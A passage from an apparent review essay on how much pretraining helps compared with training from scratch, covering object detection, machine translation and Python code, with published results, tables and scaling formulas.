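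Self-training is slower than fine-tuning a model that someone else has already pretrained. In Zoph and colleagues' experiments, pretraining made training on COCO 1.3 to 8 times faster, with the largest speedup on the smallest subset.

### Classifying an image and locating objects

He et al. and Zoph et al. attribute the weak results of ImageNet pretraining to a poor match with detection. A network can classify a photograph of a dog without locating the dog, so training it to classify may discard information about position. The detailed scores support this explanation. In He et al.'s experiments, detectors trained from scratch beat pretrained ones by only 0.1 to 0.3 points at an overlap threshold of 0.5, but by 0.8 to 1.0 at 0.75, which requires more precise boxes. On the related task of locating people's joints, training from scratch matched pretraining without any extra passes over the data.

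Other results are harder to reconcile with this explanation. Zoph and colleagues mention an earlier finding that pretraining on Open Images, which does have boxes, also hurt performance on COCO. They conclude that both the task and the annotations have to match. But self-training on Open Images photographs raised their own detector from 44.3 to 46.0, so the photographs themselves were useful.

Vasconcelos, Birodkar and Dumoulin (2022), in *Proper Reuse of Image Classification Features Improves Object Detection*, suggest that long fine-tuning is partly why pretraining loses its advantage. They froze the pretrained backbone, so training on COCO changed only the other layers. With a ResNet-101 backbone and elaborate detection layers, the frozen version scored 51.8, compared with 51.1 after ordinary fine-tuning and 50.4 from scratch. Pretraining on 300 million photographs instead of ImageNet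 raised the frozen version to 52.8 but left the fine-tuned one at 51.1. With simpler detection layers, however, freezing an ImageNet backbone lowered the score by 6.5 points.

Classification features therefore seem to contain much of what a detector needs, provided that the later layers are powerful enough to extract it. The problem would then be almost the opposite of ossification, since the pretrained weights change too much. Ordinary fine-tuning also did slightly better than training from scratch in all four detectors that Vasconcelos and colleagues tried, so the loss that Zoph and colleagues measured is not a general rule. *Understanding the Effects of Pre Training for Object Detectors via Eigenspectrum* (Shinya, 2019) found that pretrained and from-scratch detectors behave differently even when their accuracy is similar.

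### Better pretraining restored the edge

The strongest evidence against generalizing from the 2018 results came from a team that included He, Girshick and Dollár. In *Benchmarking Detection Transfer Learning with Vision Transformers*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2021) tested Mask R-CNN with transformer backbones of two sizes, each initialized in five ways. They trained the from-scratch versions for up to 400 passes through COCO and the pretrained versions for up to 100.

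| Starting weights | AP, smaller backbone | AP, larger backbone |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 48.9 | 50.7 |
| ImageNet with class labels | 47.9 | 49.3 |
| MoCo v3 (no labels) | 47.9 | 49.3 |
| BEiT (no labels) | 49.8 | 53.3 |
| MAE (no labels) | 50.3 | 53.3 |

Pretraining on ImageNet class labels was again worse than no pretraining. But MAE, which hides parts of a photograph and trains the network to fill them in, beat random weights by 1.4 points with the smaller backbone and 2.6 with the larger. Both methods used the same ImageNet photographs, so the difference came from how the network was trained. Dropping the labels was not enough, since MoCo v3, which trains a network to recognise altered versions of the same photograph, did no better than class labels. SimCLR, a similar method, had lowered the score of Zoph and colleagues' detector by 0.7 points.

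These results support a narrower version of the domain-match explanation, in which the pretraining task matters more than the photographs. To fill in a missing region, a network has to represent what is where in the image. The detectors' errors fit this account. All five versions were about equally good at naming objects they had located correctly, but those pretrained with MAE and BEiT missed fewer objects and placed boxes more accurately than those pretrained with class labels did.

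In a second experiment, reported in *Exploring Plain Vision Transformer Backbones for Object Detection*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2022) adapted the same kind of backbone more simply and measured even larger gains from MAE, of 3.1 and 4.6 points over random weights. In both experiments the larger backbone gained more, perhaps because a larger network needs more examples than COCO contains. Both used the full training set of 118,000 images, so if masked pretraining has a break-even point on COCO-like data, it presumably lies above that size for these models. The experiments do not show whether a few million labelled images would be enough to reach it.

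By 2025, the leading detectors relied on pretraining at a much larger scale. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a backbone with 7 billion parameters that learned from unlabelled images alone. The detection system kept this backbone frozen and trained only 100 million other parameters. It reached 65.6 AP, or 66.1 when it combined predictions from several image sizes. The closest competing detectors fine-tuned their pretrained backbones and scored between 65.1 and 65.4 at a single size. The comparison did not include a detector trained from random weights, so it does not measure how much pretraining helps at this scale.

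Detectors built for speed score lower. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports 40.9 to 57.5 AP for a family of them and notes that competing transformer detectors often depend on large pretrained backbones. Many of those backbones are trained first on four million unlabelled images and then on ImageNet, according to *Le-DETR* (2026). Developers often pretrain the detection layers too, on Objects365, a larger collection of photographs with boxes than COCO. *GTR* (2026) does this, discards just the layer that names categories, and then needs only 30 passes through COCO.

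The finding from 2018 to 2020 has therefore held up for the pretraining those experiments mostly tested, ImageNet classification followed by ordinary fine-tuning, but it does not extend to pretraining in general. It also depended on COCO counting as a large dataset, whereas *DINOv3* calls COCO small and uses Objects365 for that reason.

COCO scores may also understate what pretraining now contributes, since the test photographs closely resemble the training ones. On COCO-O, which shows the same categories in six unfamiliar settings, *DINOv3* led its nearest rival by 2.4 points, compared with 0.2 on COCO. Training on task data alone also works less well for rare objects. LVIS, a dataset of about 100,000 images, has 1,203 categories, many with fewer than ten training examples. In the 2022 experiments, even pretraining with class labels, on a larger version of ImageNet, significantly improved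 detection of the rare categories in LVIS, although it had barely helped on COCO.

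## Translating between languages with abundant parallel text

Translation between major languages was long the standard example of a task where pretraining adds little, and Wang and colleagues cited it as such before turning to reviews. These languages have plenty of parallel text (sentences paired with their translations) for training. Large collections come from the European Parliament, the United Nations, film subtitles and multilingual websites.

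The usual automatic score, BLEU, compares a system's output with a human reference translation. It measures the shares of the output's single words and runs of two, three and four words that also occur in the reference. The score is the geometric mean of these four shares, with a penalty for output that is too short. Suppose the reference is "She put the letters back in the drawer" and the system writes "into" instead of "in". The shares are 7/8, 5/7, 3/6 and 2/5, so this harmless change lowers the score from 100 to 59. Researchers compute BLEU over a whole test set, which partly averages out such effects, but wording that resembles the reference still scores higher.

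Translation researchers can also use text that nobody has translated, through a method called back-translation. To train an English-to-German system, for example, they run German text through a German-to-English system and train on the resulting pairs, with the machine-made English as input and the original German as the desired output. Mistakes in the English do limited harm, because the system still learns to produce German that people wrote. Like image augmentation, back-translation creates extra training examples, but it also brings in text from outside the parallel data. A translation system trained from scratch may therefore have learned from a great deal of untranslated text without any pretraining.

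### When pretraining added almost nothing

Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019) introduced T5, a family of transformers pretrained on English web text, in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*. They compared their pretrained baseline model with the same model trained from random weights. Pretraining raised BLEU from 24.0 to 27.7 for English to Romanian, which had about 600,000 sentence pairs, and from 25.9 to 27.0 for English to German, which had several million. For English to French, which had about 40 million pairs, BLEU rose from 39.77 to 39.82, less than the normal variation between training runs.

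The largest T5 model, with 11 billion parameters, scored 32.1 on German and 43.4 on French. The best earlier scores were 33.8 and 43.8, from systems that used back-translation and no pretraining. T5's pretraining text was only in English, though, so the model could learn little from it about writing German or French.

Isik, Ponomareva and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Downstream Task Performance of Large Language Models*, removed that limitation. They pretrained a T5 model with 3 billion parameters on web text in English, German, French or Romanian, or on mixtures of English with one of the others, for up to 131 billion tokens. At several points along the way they fine-tuned the model on parallel text, using either the full training set or a small random part of it. When half the pretraining text was English and half was in the target language, BLEU followed

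BLEU = (log(A × D^α))^β

where D is the number of pretraining tokens, and A, α and β are constants fitted separately for each fine-tuning set. Each tenfold increase in D adds the same amount inside the outer brackets, and a small β means that little of this reaches the score. The fitted β was 1.28 for the smallest Romanian set and 0.16 for the full French one.

The table shows the relative increase in BLEU that the fitted constants predict when pretraining grows from 10 billion to 100 billion tokens. The reported sizes of the fine-tuning sets seem to include padding, because the full sets average 512 tokens per sentence pair, which is the model's maximum input length. The second column therefore gives the estimated number of pairs.

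| Fine-tuning set, as reported | Approximate sentence pairs | Rise in BLEU from ten times more pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Romanian, 625,000 tokens | 1,200 | 121% |
| Romanian, 3 million | 6,000 | 70% |
| German, 6 million | 12,000 | 54% |
| German, 31 million | 60,000 | 32% |
| French, 42 million | 80,000 | 29% |
| French, 210 million | 410,000 | 21% |
| Romanian, 312 million (full) | 610,000 | 26% |
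| German, 3 billion (full) | 6 million | 6% |
| French, 21 billion (full) | 41 million | 2% |

The gains mostly shrink as the number of pairs grows, whatever the language. The exception is the full Romanian set, which gained slightly more than the French set of 410,000 pairs. Isik and colleagues conclude that pretraining brings little or no improvement over random weights on the largest sets. That is clearest for French and German. On the full Romanian set, the fitted curve still rises by about a quarter, which agrees with the T5 result. Pretraining therefore probably stopped mattering somewhere between 600,000 and 6 million pairs.

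The random-weight copies may not have trained for long, either. The paper lists 300 fine-tuning steps, enough for fewer than 40,000 pairs. But it also reports that fine-tuning took five to seven hours, while a million steps of pretraining took 15 to 20 hours, so the intended figure is presumably 300,000 steps, or roughly one pass through the French data.

### More pretraining and worse translations

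When the pretraining text was less suitable, extra pretraining sometimes lowered translation quality. When Isik and colleagues pretrained on English alone and fine-tuned on either of the smaller French sets, BLEU rose at first and then fluctuated or fell. The same happened with translation into French after pretraining on German or Romanian alone. Pretraining on French alone avoided this problem and worked almost as well as the balanced mixture. Isik and colleagues suggest that the target language matters more because the model has to write in it.

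Yet cross-entropy improved throughout, even where BLEU got worse. Cross-entropy measures how little probability the model gives to each correct next token, so lower is better. It followed a separate curve, E + A/D^α, which always falls as D grows. The two measures can disagree because cross-entropy tests the model's prediction of each token given the correct preceding tokens, whereas BLEU scores a full translation the model generates from its own previous tokens, including any mistakes. A team that tracked only cross-entropy would therefore have continued pretraining even as it made the translations worse.

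Poor domain match does not always make scores fluctuate. Translation into German improved smoothly even after pretraining on French or Romanian alone. Scores from COMET, a neural network trained to predict human ratings, also fluctuated, so the problem was not specific to BLEU.

### When parallel text does harm

In these experiments more parallel text always helped. But in *A Paradigm Shift in Machine Translation*, Xu, Kim and colleagues (2023) found that too much of it hurt a stronger model, the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's open language model LLaMA-2. They fine-tuned it on up to 20 million English-Russian sentence pairs. Its scores peaked at 10,000 to 100,000 pairs and then declined. With 20 million, it translated about as well as a copy trained from random weights, so the parallel text had apparently erased what the model learned in pretraining. Vasconcelos and colleagues similarly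 found that ordinary fine-tuning can change a detector's pretrained backbone too much.

Xu and colleagues therefore used parallel text sparingly in their translation model, ALMA. They first trained LLaMA-2 further on ordinary text in each language, and then on only about 58,000 carefully translated sentence pairs. When translating out of English, the 7-billion-parameter version scored an average of 16 BLEU points higher than zero-shot LLaMA-2. The 13-billion-parameter version outperformed, on average, NLLB-54B, a much larger dedicated translation model that Meta trained on parallel text in some 200 languages.

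Another adapted model, BigTranslate, was trained on 300 million parallel sentence pairs and barely improved on zero-shot LLaMA-2 except when translating into Chinese. That comparison is less controlled, since BigTranslate started from an older version of LLaMA and covered many more languages. Data quality could also explain part of ALMA's success, because large parallel collections contain many bad translations scraped from the web.

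### Language models at the top of the rankings

The annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) invites teams to translate the same unseen texts and has people judge the results. In its 2024 findings paper, subtitled "The LLM Era is Here but MT is Not Solved Yet", Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general-purpose model, was in the top group for nine of eleven language pairs. Liao, Herold and colleagues (2024), in *IKUN for WMT24 General MT Task*, adapted a smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, to all eleven directions. On automatic metrics, it came first in six of them among systems limited to approved models and data.

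The Icelandic entry described in *Cogs in a Machine, Doing What They're Meant to Do* (2024) used the older approach of dedicated transformers trained with repeated rounds of back-translation. But its developers also trained them on sentence pairs generated by a version of ALMA, so the models relied indirectly on pretraining. A year later, the same team entered an adapted language model.

Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that all but one of the outside entries used generative language models. For most languages, annotators marked the errors in each passage and then gave it a score from 0 to 100. The table shows results for translation from English. In the table, a "tuned model" is a language model that its developers trained further for translation.

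| Target language | Best general model | Best tuned model | Human translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 86.9 | 88.4 | 82.1 |
| Japanese | 85.8 | 85.7 | 89.2 |
| Italian | 79.4 | 79.4 | not entered |
| Ukrainian | 90.3 | 90.0 | 87.3 |
| Czech | 88.7 | 87.1 | 84.5 |
| Russian | 83.4 | 80.2 | 70.5 |
| Estonian | 78.8 | 72.6 | 83.1 |
| Icelandic | 77.6 | 63.2 | 87.5 |
| Bhojpuri | 94.9 | 91.1 | 92.6 |
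| Maasai | 9.8 | 4.8 | 9.6 |

The best general model was Gemini 2.5 Pro in every row except Chinese, where it was Claude 4. The tuned models scored almost as well in the languages with the most parallel text, and in Chinese one of them, built on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, came first. The general models had a larger lead in the four smaller languages at the bottom of the table, especially Icelandic. (Another Icelandic entry scored 68.3, but it relied on prompting Claude.) The Maasai translations were mostly unusable, and systems often wrote Swahili instead. Even the professional translation scored below 10, and the annotators agreed poorly, so the Maasai scores are weak evidence of anything except that there is much room for improvement.

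Both kinds of model in the table are pretrained. Charles University in Prague entered two models trained from scratch on parallel text, each with under a billion parameters, but neither passed the automatic screening for human evaluation. A 3.3-billion-parameter version of NLLB reached human evaluation for three languages. It scored 75.6 in Bhojpuri, 53.5 in Serbian and 24.1 in Icelandic, where Gemini scored 77.6.

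WMT planned to have human judges assess every 2026 entry and compare translations directly. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) ranked the 2026 systems automatically, placing general models such as GPT 5.5 near the top and small open models near the bottom. Machine translations corrected by people had the best average rank, while translations that people wrote from scratch ranked near the middle. This ranking is a weaker guide than the 2025 ratings because a language model did the judging.

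Some teams now put more effort into using the models than into training them. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, generated several candidate translations for each passage and had language models choose the best by comparing them in pairs. In 2025 the same team had tuned a 12-billion-parameter model on synthetic data.

### Why the ranking changed

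Changes in how researchers judge translations probably account for some of the change. BLEU penalises good translations that differ from the reference. Human translations were in the top group for only 6 of 15 language pairs in 2025, so the reference is often not the best translation available. This puts a ceiling on BLEU, much like the one on review ratings, that may have hidden some of pretraining's benefit on large parallel sets. But COMET also showed little benefit there, so BLEU cannot be the whole explanation.

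Newer metrics also have faults. Shy-hunyuan-MT, a tuned 7-billion-parameter model, came first in the 2025 automatic rankings for all but one language pair, but its developers had used similar metrics to train it, and human judges placed it lower. Damaged references can also change a ranking. When *REBEAL* (2026) swapped names in the references for nine systems, the order of 8 of the 36 pairs reversed under chrF, a relative of BLEU that compares runs of characters. Human ratings avoid these problems but are noisy, and agreement among the annotators for Chinese was low, so a lead of one or two points there means little. None of these problems could plausibly explain a 53-point gap between Gemini and NLLB in Icelandic.

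Document context is another possible reason. WMT now supplies whole documents, and a system that reads a full document can keep names and pronouns consistent. GPT-4.1 could translate 97% of the 2025 material a document at a time, whereas Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters could do this for 27% and had to translate the rest by paragraph. But DeepSeek V3 could do it for only 57% and still scored slightly higher than GPT-4.1 in Chinese and clearly higher in Czech. One of the from-scratch entries from Prague also translated at the document level, but it did not reach human evaluation.

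That leaves the scale of pretraining, which I think matters most, although more tokens alone may not be enough. Qwen-2.5 was pretrained on 18 trillion tokens, nearly 140 times the most that Isik and colleagues used. Their curve for the full German set, extended to that many tokens, predicts only about 9% more BLEU.

The leading models are also far larger than 3 billion parameters and are pretrained on many more languages. Many websites publish the same page in two languages, so the pretraining data almost certainly includes a good deal of parallel text. This makes it harder to distinguish pretraining data from task data.

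The WMT rankings cannot separate these influences, because no entrant trained a model of that size from random weights on parallel text alone. They show that pretrained models now win even where parallel text is abundant, but not how much of their lead would remain against an equally large model without pretraining.

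## From English text to Python code

Experiments on computer code measure pretraining's contribution more cleanly than the WMT rankings do. Hernandez and colleagues at OpenAI pretrained language models on English text, then calculated how many characters of Python training data the pretraining could replace.

The models were all transformers. Some trained only on Python, starting from random weights. Others trained first on English web pages, Wikipedia and books, then on Python. The rest were pretrained on an equal mix of English text and code in other languages, such as C, Java and JavaScript, before training on Python. Model sizes and amounts of Python each spanned four orders of magnitude, with the Python drawn from 22 billion characters of public code on GitHub. Every model trained until further training stopped helping, which avoided the mistake that distorted early comparisons of object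 detectors.

Hernandez and colleagues scored each model by its cross-entropy on Python files it had not seen, a measure that does not test whether the model can write a working program. They converted these scores into effective data transferred, or D_T. Suppose a pretrained model fine-tuned on 1 million characters of Python reaches the same cross-entropy as a model of the same size trained from scratch on 50 million. D_T is then 49 million characters, the additional Python that the model without pretraining needed.

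### A formula for transfer

When Python was scarce, a simple formula fitted the results well:

D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β

D_F is the number of characters of Python in the fine-tuning data, and N is the number of parameters, not counting embeddings. The constants depend on the pretraining data.

| Pretraining data | k | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| English text | 19,000 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Half text, half other code | 210,000 | 0.096 | 0.38 |

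The exponent β describes how transfer grows with model size. With β at 0.38, a model ten times larger gets about 2.4 times as much transfer from pretraining. Because β was the same for both kinds of pretraining data, Hernandez and colleagues suggest that it depends only on the architecture and the target data.

The exponent α describes how transfer grows with the amount of Python. If α were 0, pretraining would be worth a fixed amount of extra data, like the online shop's 10,000 extra messages. If α were 1, pretraining would multiply the task data by the same factor however much there was. α is 0.18, so ten times as much Python makes pretraining worth only about 1.5 times as many characters.

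Hernandez and colleagues treat α as a measure of distance between the two kinds of data, with smaller values meaning a closer match. In the extreme case, if the pretraining data were itself Python, pretraining would add a fixed number of characters, so α would be 0.

The table applies the formula to a model with 40 million parameters.

| Python for fine-tuning (characters) | D_T from text | D_T ÷ D_F | D_T from text and other code | D_T ÷ D_F |
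|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 140 million | 470 | 550 million | 1,800 |
| 30 million | 330 million | 11 | 850 million | 28 |
| 550 million | 550 million | 1 | 1.1 billion | 2 |

On the measured curve for this model, the ratio at 300,000 characters is closer to 1,000 than to the formula's 470. The formula was fit to models of many sizes at once, so a twofold error for one of them is not surprising. The steep fall in the ratio matters more here, because it means pretraining adds proportionally less as the amount of Python data grows.

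Other programming languages helped less than expected. Adding them made pretraining worth about 11 times as much with almost no Python, but only 3.8 times as much with 300,000 characters of Python and 2.6 times with 30 million. Hernandez and colleagues had guessed that the gain with very little Python would be more than tenfold. They conclude that where enough Python exists, training on it is much better than training on other languages.

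The formula also gives a rule of thumb for choosing between collecting more data and using a larger model. Because β is about twice α for pretraining on text, a tenfold larger model raises D_T about as much as a hundredfold larger set of Python. The comparison is imperfect because D_T is measured against a from-scratch model of the same size, and a given amount of Python can help a larger model more.

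The English text may have accidentally contained some Python, which could explain the apparent transfer. Before fine-tuning, the larger models predicted Python about as well as if they had trained from scratch on an amount of Python equal to 0.3% of their text. Hernandez and colleagues therefore added a known 0.3% of Python to the text. If accidental Python fully explained the original result, and each character counted once, this should have doubled the effective data. The effective data instead rose 4.5-fold, so each added character had the effect of about 3.5 characters of Python without the English text. At that rate, about 0.09% of accidental Python could have produced the original effect, but most of the benefit would still have come from the surrounding text.

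They also made a much more speculative estimate for GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. The formula implies that its text pretraining was equivalent to 370 million characters of Python before it was given any examples, and that 300 characters of examples would multiply this by 2.8. That might help explain why large models learn from a few examples in a prompt. But the estimate extrapolates the formula by two orders of magnitude in model size and five in data, and it treats examples in a prompt as if they were fine-tuning data.

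### Where the formula breaks down

Hernandez and colleagues fitted the formula only where data was scarce, meaning that the dataset was less than a tenth of the size a given model would need to get within 1% of the loss it would reach with unlimited Python.

It is still useful to ask when pretraining would stop being worth more than the task data itself. Setting D_T equal to D_F gives

D_F = k × D_F^α × N^β

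D_F^(1 − α) = k × N^β

D_F = (k × N^β)^(1/(1 − α))

For pretraining on text, the right-hand side grows as N^(0.38/0.82), or about N^0.46. With 40 million parameters, the two quantities are equal at about 550 million characters, and each tenfold increase in model size multiplies that figure by about 2.9.

Pretraining still doubles the effective data at this point, so it is not a break-even point. The formula has no break-even point, since D_T is always positive. This point also lies outside the range where the formula was fitted. The fit gets worse there, although less so for models pretrained only on text. When data is plentiful, the loss curves nearly overlap, so a tiny difference in loss can look like a huge difference in effective data.

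The extrapolation fails badly for the smallest models. For a model with 1 million parameters, the formula predicts that pretraining on text will double the effective data at about 100 million characters of Python. In the experiments, however, models of this size did better without pretraining once they had more than about 100 million characters.

Hernandez and colleagues call this effect ossification. They compare pretraining in this situation to bad starting weights that the model has trouble recovering from. The small pretrained models still fell short with 10 or even 100 times as much Python as a model of their size needs to get within 1% of its best loss.

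Hernandez and colleagues are careful not to generalise from this. Their training settings came from earlier work on training language models from scratch on ordinary text, and they tried only a few other learning rates for fine-tuning. Better settings might have helped the pretrained models, but they did not investigate this. They also say that larger models might behave quite differently. Still, they count the result as evidence for the intuition that, with unlimited task data, it is best to train only on that data.

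### Longer pretraining and fragile weights

A related problem has since appeared in much larger models. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters, to follow instructions. The copies had been saved at different stages of pretraining. The one pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on an instruction-following test than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on several standard benchmarks. Overall, it did about as well as a copy pretrained on only 1.5 trillion tokens. Before fine-tuning, however, more pretraining had always helped.

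The saved copies came from a single training run in which the learning rate gradually fell, so they differed in learning rate as well as in amount of pretraining. To separate the two, Springer and colleagues pretrained small models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, letting the learning rate fall to zero each time. They then added random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise damaged models more when they had been pretrained longer, and fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had a similar effect.

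They explain this with a simple linear network, which learns the strongest patterns in its pretraining data first and the weaker ones later. Suppose the network learns a new pattern of strength σ, and noise of size γ then disturbs its weights. Compared with a network that stopped before learning the pattern, its loss changes by at least

(2dγ² − σ) × σ

where d is the number of inputs. The σ² part is the benefit of knowing the pattern, and the 2dγ²σ part is the extra damage from the noise. Strong patterns are worth learning, but patterns weaker than 2dγ² leave the disturbed network worse off. A larger disturbance raises that threshold, so pretraining becomes harmful sooner.

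The two experiments measured different things, so this result is not simply ossification at a larger scale. Hernandez and colleagues compared pretraining with no pretraining when task data was plentiful. Springer and colleagues compared longer with shorter pretraining, and much of the damage they found was to abilities the fine-tuning data did not cover. When they tuned the learning rate for each task, very long pretraining worsened the small models' results on the task itself for two classification datasets. When the models were fine-tuned on Python, it worsened only their predictions of ordinary web text.

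The effect also did not appear in a 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo with up to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. That is only about 430 tokens per parameter, whereas the smaller model's problems began at around 2,500. If this ratio sets the threshold, which Springer and colleagues did not test, a 7-billion-parameter model would reach it after about 17 trillion tokens. Qwen-2.5 was pretrained on 18 trillion, so the question matters in practice.

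### Larger models with far more code

When OpenAI built Codex, an early model for writing Python, it expected to benefit from starting with GPT-3 models, which already handled English well. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) reports that, to the developers' surprise, starting with them did not improve the results. The developers suggest that the reason may be the large amount of Python they had for training, 159 gigabytes. They used the pretrained models anyway because training converged faster.

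The transfer formula is at least consistent with this. For the largest Codex model, with 12 billion parameters, it gives text pretraining a value equivalent to about 13 billion characters of Python. That is only 8% of the roughly 159 billion characters the developers already had, and an 8% larger dataset would barely change the loss.

Meta found a much larger benefit two years later. *Code Llama* (2023) describes a family of models that started from Llama 2, which had been pretrained on 2 trillion tokens, and then trained on 500 billion more, 85% of them code. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the developers also trained the same architecture from random weights on the same 500 billion tokens. By the end, the from-scratch model had only reached the loss that the pretrained one had reached 240 billion tokens earlier, and the gap was still growing.

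By Hernandez and colleagues' measure, pretraining was worth 240 billion tokens when the model had trained on 260 billion. Their formula for text pretraining would give about 5 billion, assuming three characters per token. The model showed no sign of ossification, even with a very large amount of task data.

Part of the difference is that Llama 2's pretraining data included 80 billion tokens of code, so its head start did not come only from ordinary text. The developers also measured loss on the training mixture, 15% of which was not mostly code, and a model pretrained on text would do well on that part. A more basic limitation is that the formula has no term for the amount of pretraining. It describes the models that Hernandez and colleagues pretrained in 2021, and there was no reason to expect the same constants to hold for a model pretrained on 2 trillion tokens.

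### How transfer depends on the target

Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, did vary the amount of pretraining. The experiments used 15 saved copies of Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, from different stages of its pretraining. Barnett fine-tuned each copy on five kinds of data, in amounts from 10 to 1,100 tokens, for a total of 750 runs. The formula that fitted best was

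loss = (A × p^(−a) + G) × f^(−b) + E

where p is the number of pretraining steps and f is the number of fine-tuning tokens. E is the loss that no amount of either can remove. G, the transfer gap, sets how much loss would remain after unlimited pretraining for the fine-tuning data to remove. A small gap means that more pretraining can do most of the work, while a large one means that the model needs examples from the task itself.

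The table shows the fitted values. The last column gives the share of the removable loss that pretraining beyond Pythia's full 143,000 steps could eliminate. It is calculated from the fitted values and does not appear in Barnett's paper.

| Fine-tuning data | Transfer gap (G) | Irreducible loss (E) | Share that more pretraining could remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional encyclopedia | 2.57 | 0.54 | 2% |
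| Statistics textbook | 1.31 | 1.37 | 7% |
| Enron emails | 0.60 | 1.37 | 18% |
| House cat genome | 0.55 | 2.68 | 2% |
| Recent mathematics papers | 0.17 | 1.76 | 20% |

The fictional encyclopedia contains biographies that GPT-3.5 wrote about characters in an invented world. Text about the real world doesn't describe these characters, so it makes sense that the model needs the encyclopedia itself. For the mathematics papers, the confidence interval for the gap includes zero, so more pretraining might in principle remove almost all of the removable loss.

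The other results are harder to interpret. Pythia's pretraining data included the Enron emails but not the mathematics papers, which were too recent, yet the gap is larger for the emails. G evidently reflects more than familiarity with the data.

Barnett expected a large transfer gap for the cat genome, because DNA looks nothing like English, but the fitted gap was among the smallest. The gap is probably small because the data has a high irreducible loss. If a sequence looks almost random to the model, it can learn little from either pretraining or fine-tuning, so the gap between them will be small. The genome was also the only dataset on which loss did not fall smoothly with more pretraining. The small gap is therefore weak evidence that English helps with DNA, though the erratic results don't show that the benefit was zero.

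All of these results come from tiny amounts of task data, since 1,100 tokens is about two pages of text. Hernandez and colleagues, whose data covered a far wider range, found that the multiplier from pretraining falls steadily as task data grows. Their result is a better guide for plentiful task data than the formula, which implies that extra pretraining multiplies the value of the task data by the same factor however much there is.

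### Mixing the task data in early

So far, the models have met the task data only after pretraining. Another option is to mix it into the pretraining data from the start, repeating it as often as necessary. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, studied this at Apple with more than 2,000 training runs. In their main experiments, a small amount of German text was the scarce data and English web text was the plentiful data. The number of times the German text repeats is

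repetitions = share of German × total training tokens ÷ unique German tokens

For a model with 539 million parameters, trained on about 54 billion tokens with only 50 million unique tokens of German available, the best share of German was 1.9%, so the model saw the same German text about 20 times. An earlier rule of thumb, based on models that repeat all their data, was to stop at about four repetitions. Sedova and colleagues attribute the difference to the English text, which constantly gives the model new material and so keeps it from memorising the German.

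Repetition still has diminishing returns. They treat U unique tokens, repeated r times, as equivalent to

U × [1 + R × (1 − e^(−(r − 1)/R))]

tokens of fresh data, where R is a fitted constant. The first few repetitions count almost in full, but the total can never exceed (1 + R) × U. Too many repetitions eventually make predictions of new German text worse. Larger models reached this point sooner, but their best results were still better than those of smaller models.

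Early mixing can also improve a model that will be fine-tuned on the same data anyway. Researchers tested this with chemistry text, music notation and mathematical proofs, using about 300 million tokens of each. They pretrained models with 1 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, in some cases replacing up to 5% of the web text with one of these datasets, and then fine-tuned every model on that dataset. Early mixing lowered the final loss by 2.0% for music, 1.5% for proofs and 0.8% for chemistry.

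On proofs, the 1-billion-parameter model with early mixing outperformed a 3-billion-parameter model that was trained on proofs only during fine-tuning. It closed 81% of the gap to the larger model on music and 23% on chemistry. These figures imply that tripling the model's size lowered the loss on proofs by only about 1.1%, so the smaller model needed only a small improvement to outperform the larger one there.

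The benefit seems to come from less overfitting. Fine-tuning on one of these collections alone began to do harm after about five passes, whereas a model could see the same material more than 30 times during pretraining and still gain from it. The loss on new text from the collection during pretraining fits the formula

loss = C + A × T^(−a) + B × T^b

where T is the number of pretraining tokens. The first two terms are the loss on the repeated training text, which keeps falling. The last is the gap between that loss and the loss on new text, which keeps growing. All the constants except A depend on the share of specialised data. A fit to shares of up to 5% correctly predicted that a 10% share would start to overfit after about 70 billion tokens. The best share therefore falls as pretraining gets longer.

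This approach needs a reasonable amount of specialised data. With only 3 million tokens of music, even a 0.1% share meant repeating the music about 67 times over the full 200 billion tokens, and early mixing could give worse results than no early mixing.

When data is scarce, adding related data can be more useful than repeating the same data. *Scaling Laws for Code: Every Programming Language Matters* (2025) compared training twice on 64 billion tokens of one programming language with training once on those tokens and once on 64 billion tokens of another. For most languages with little available code, adding a second language can significantly improve results in the first.

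Mixing in ordinary text can do harm when there is plenty of code, however. Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Code*, trained 117 models on code alone, with 0.2 to 3.8 billion parameters and 2 to 128 billion tokens. They then repeated all the runs with mixtures that were 30% or 70% text. They compared models at equal amounts of code, so the text was extra. According to their fitted curves, it helped small models with little code, but a model with 940 million parameters did better on code alone at every amount of data they considered. (The clearest benefit was for a model with 32 million parameters, smaller than any they trained.)

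This seems to contradict Hernandez and colleagues, who found that larger models gain more from text. The amount of code probably explains much of the difference. Under the transfer formula, text pretraining is worth as much to a model with 940 million parameters as the Python data itself when there are about 2.4 billion characters of Python. At roughly three characters per token, even the smallest dataset that Luo and colleagues used was more than twice that size, so text had less to add. Their models also had to keep predicting text throughout training, whereas a model that switches to code after pretraining can forget some of what it learned about text.

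## Competition mathematics and programming without pretraining

Much of the evidence on code concerns next-token prediction, but in June 2026 Hassid and colleagues tested problem solving. They trained models with the Qwen-2.5 architecture on worked solutions to hard mathematics and programming problems. The models that started from random weights still solved a good share of the test problems.

Training on worked solutions is a standard part of post-training, the stage after pretraining in which a language model learns to answer questions and reason step by step. Developers usually follow this training with reinforcement learning, which Hassid and colleagues left out.

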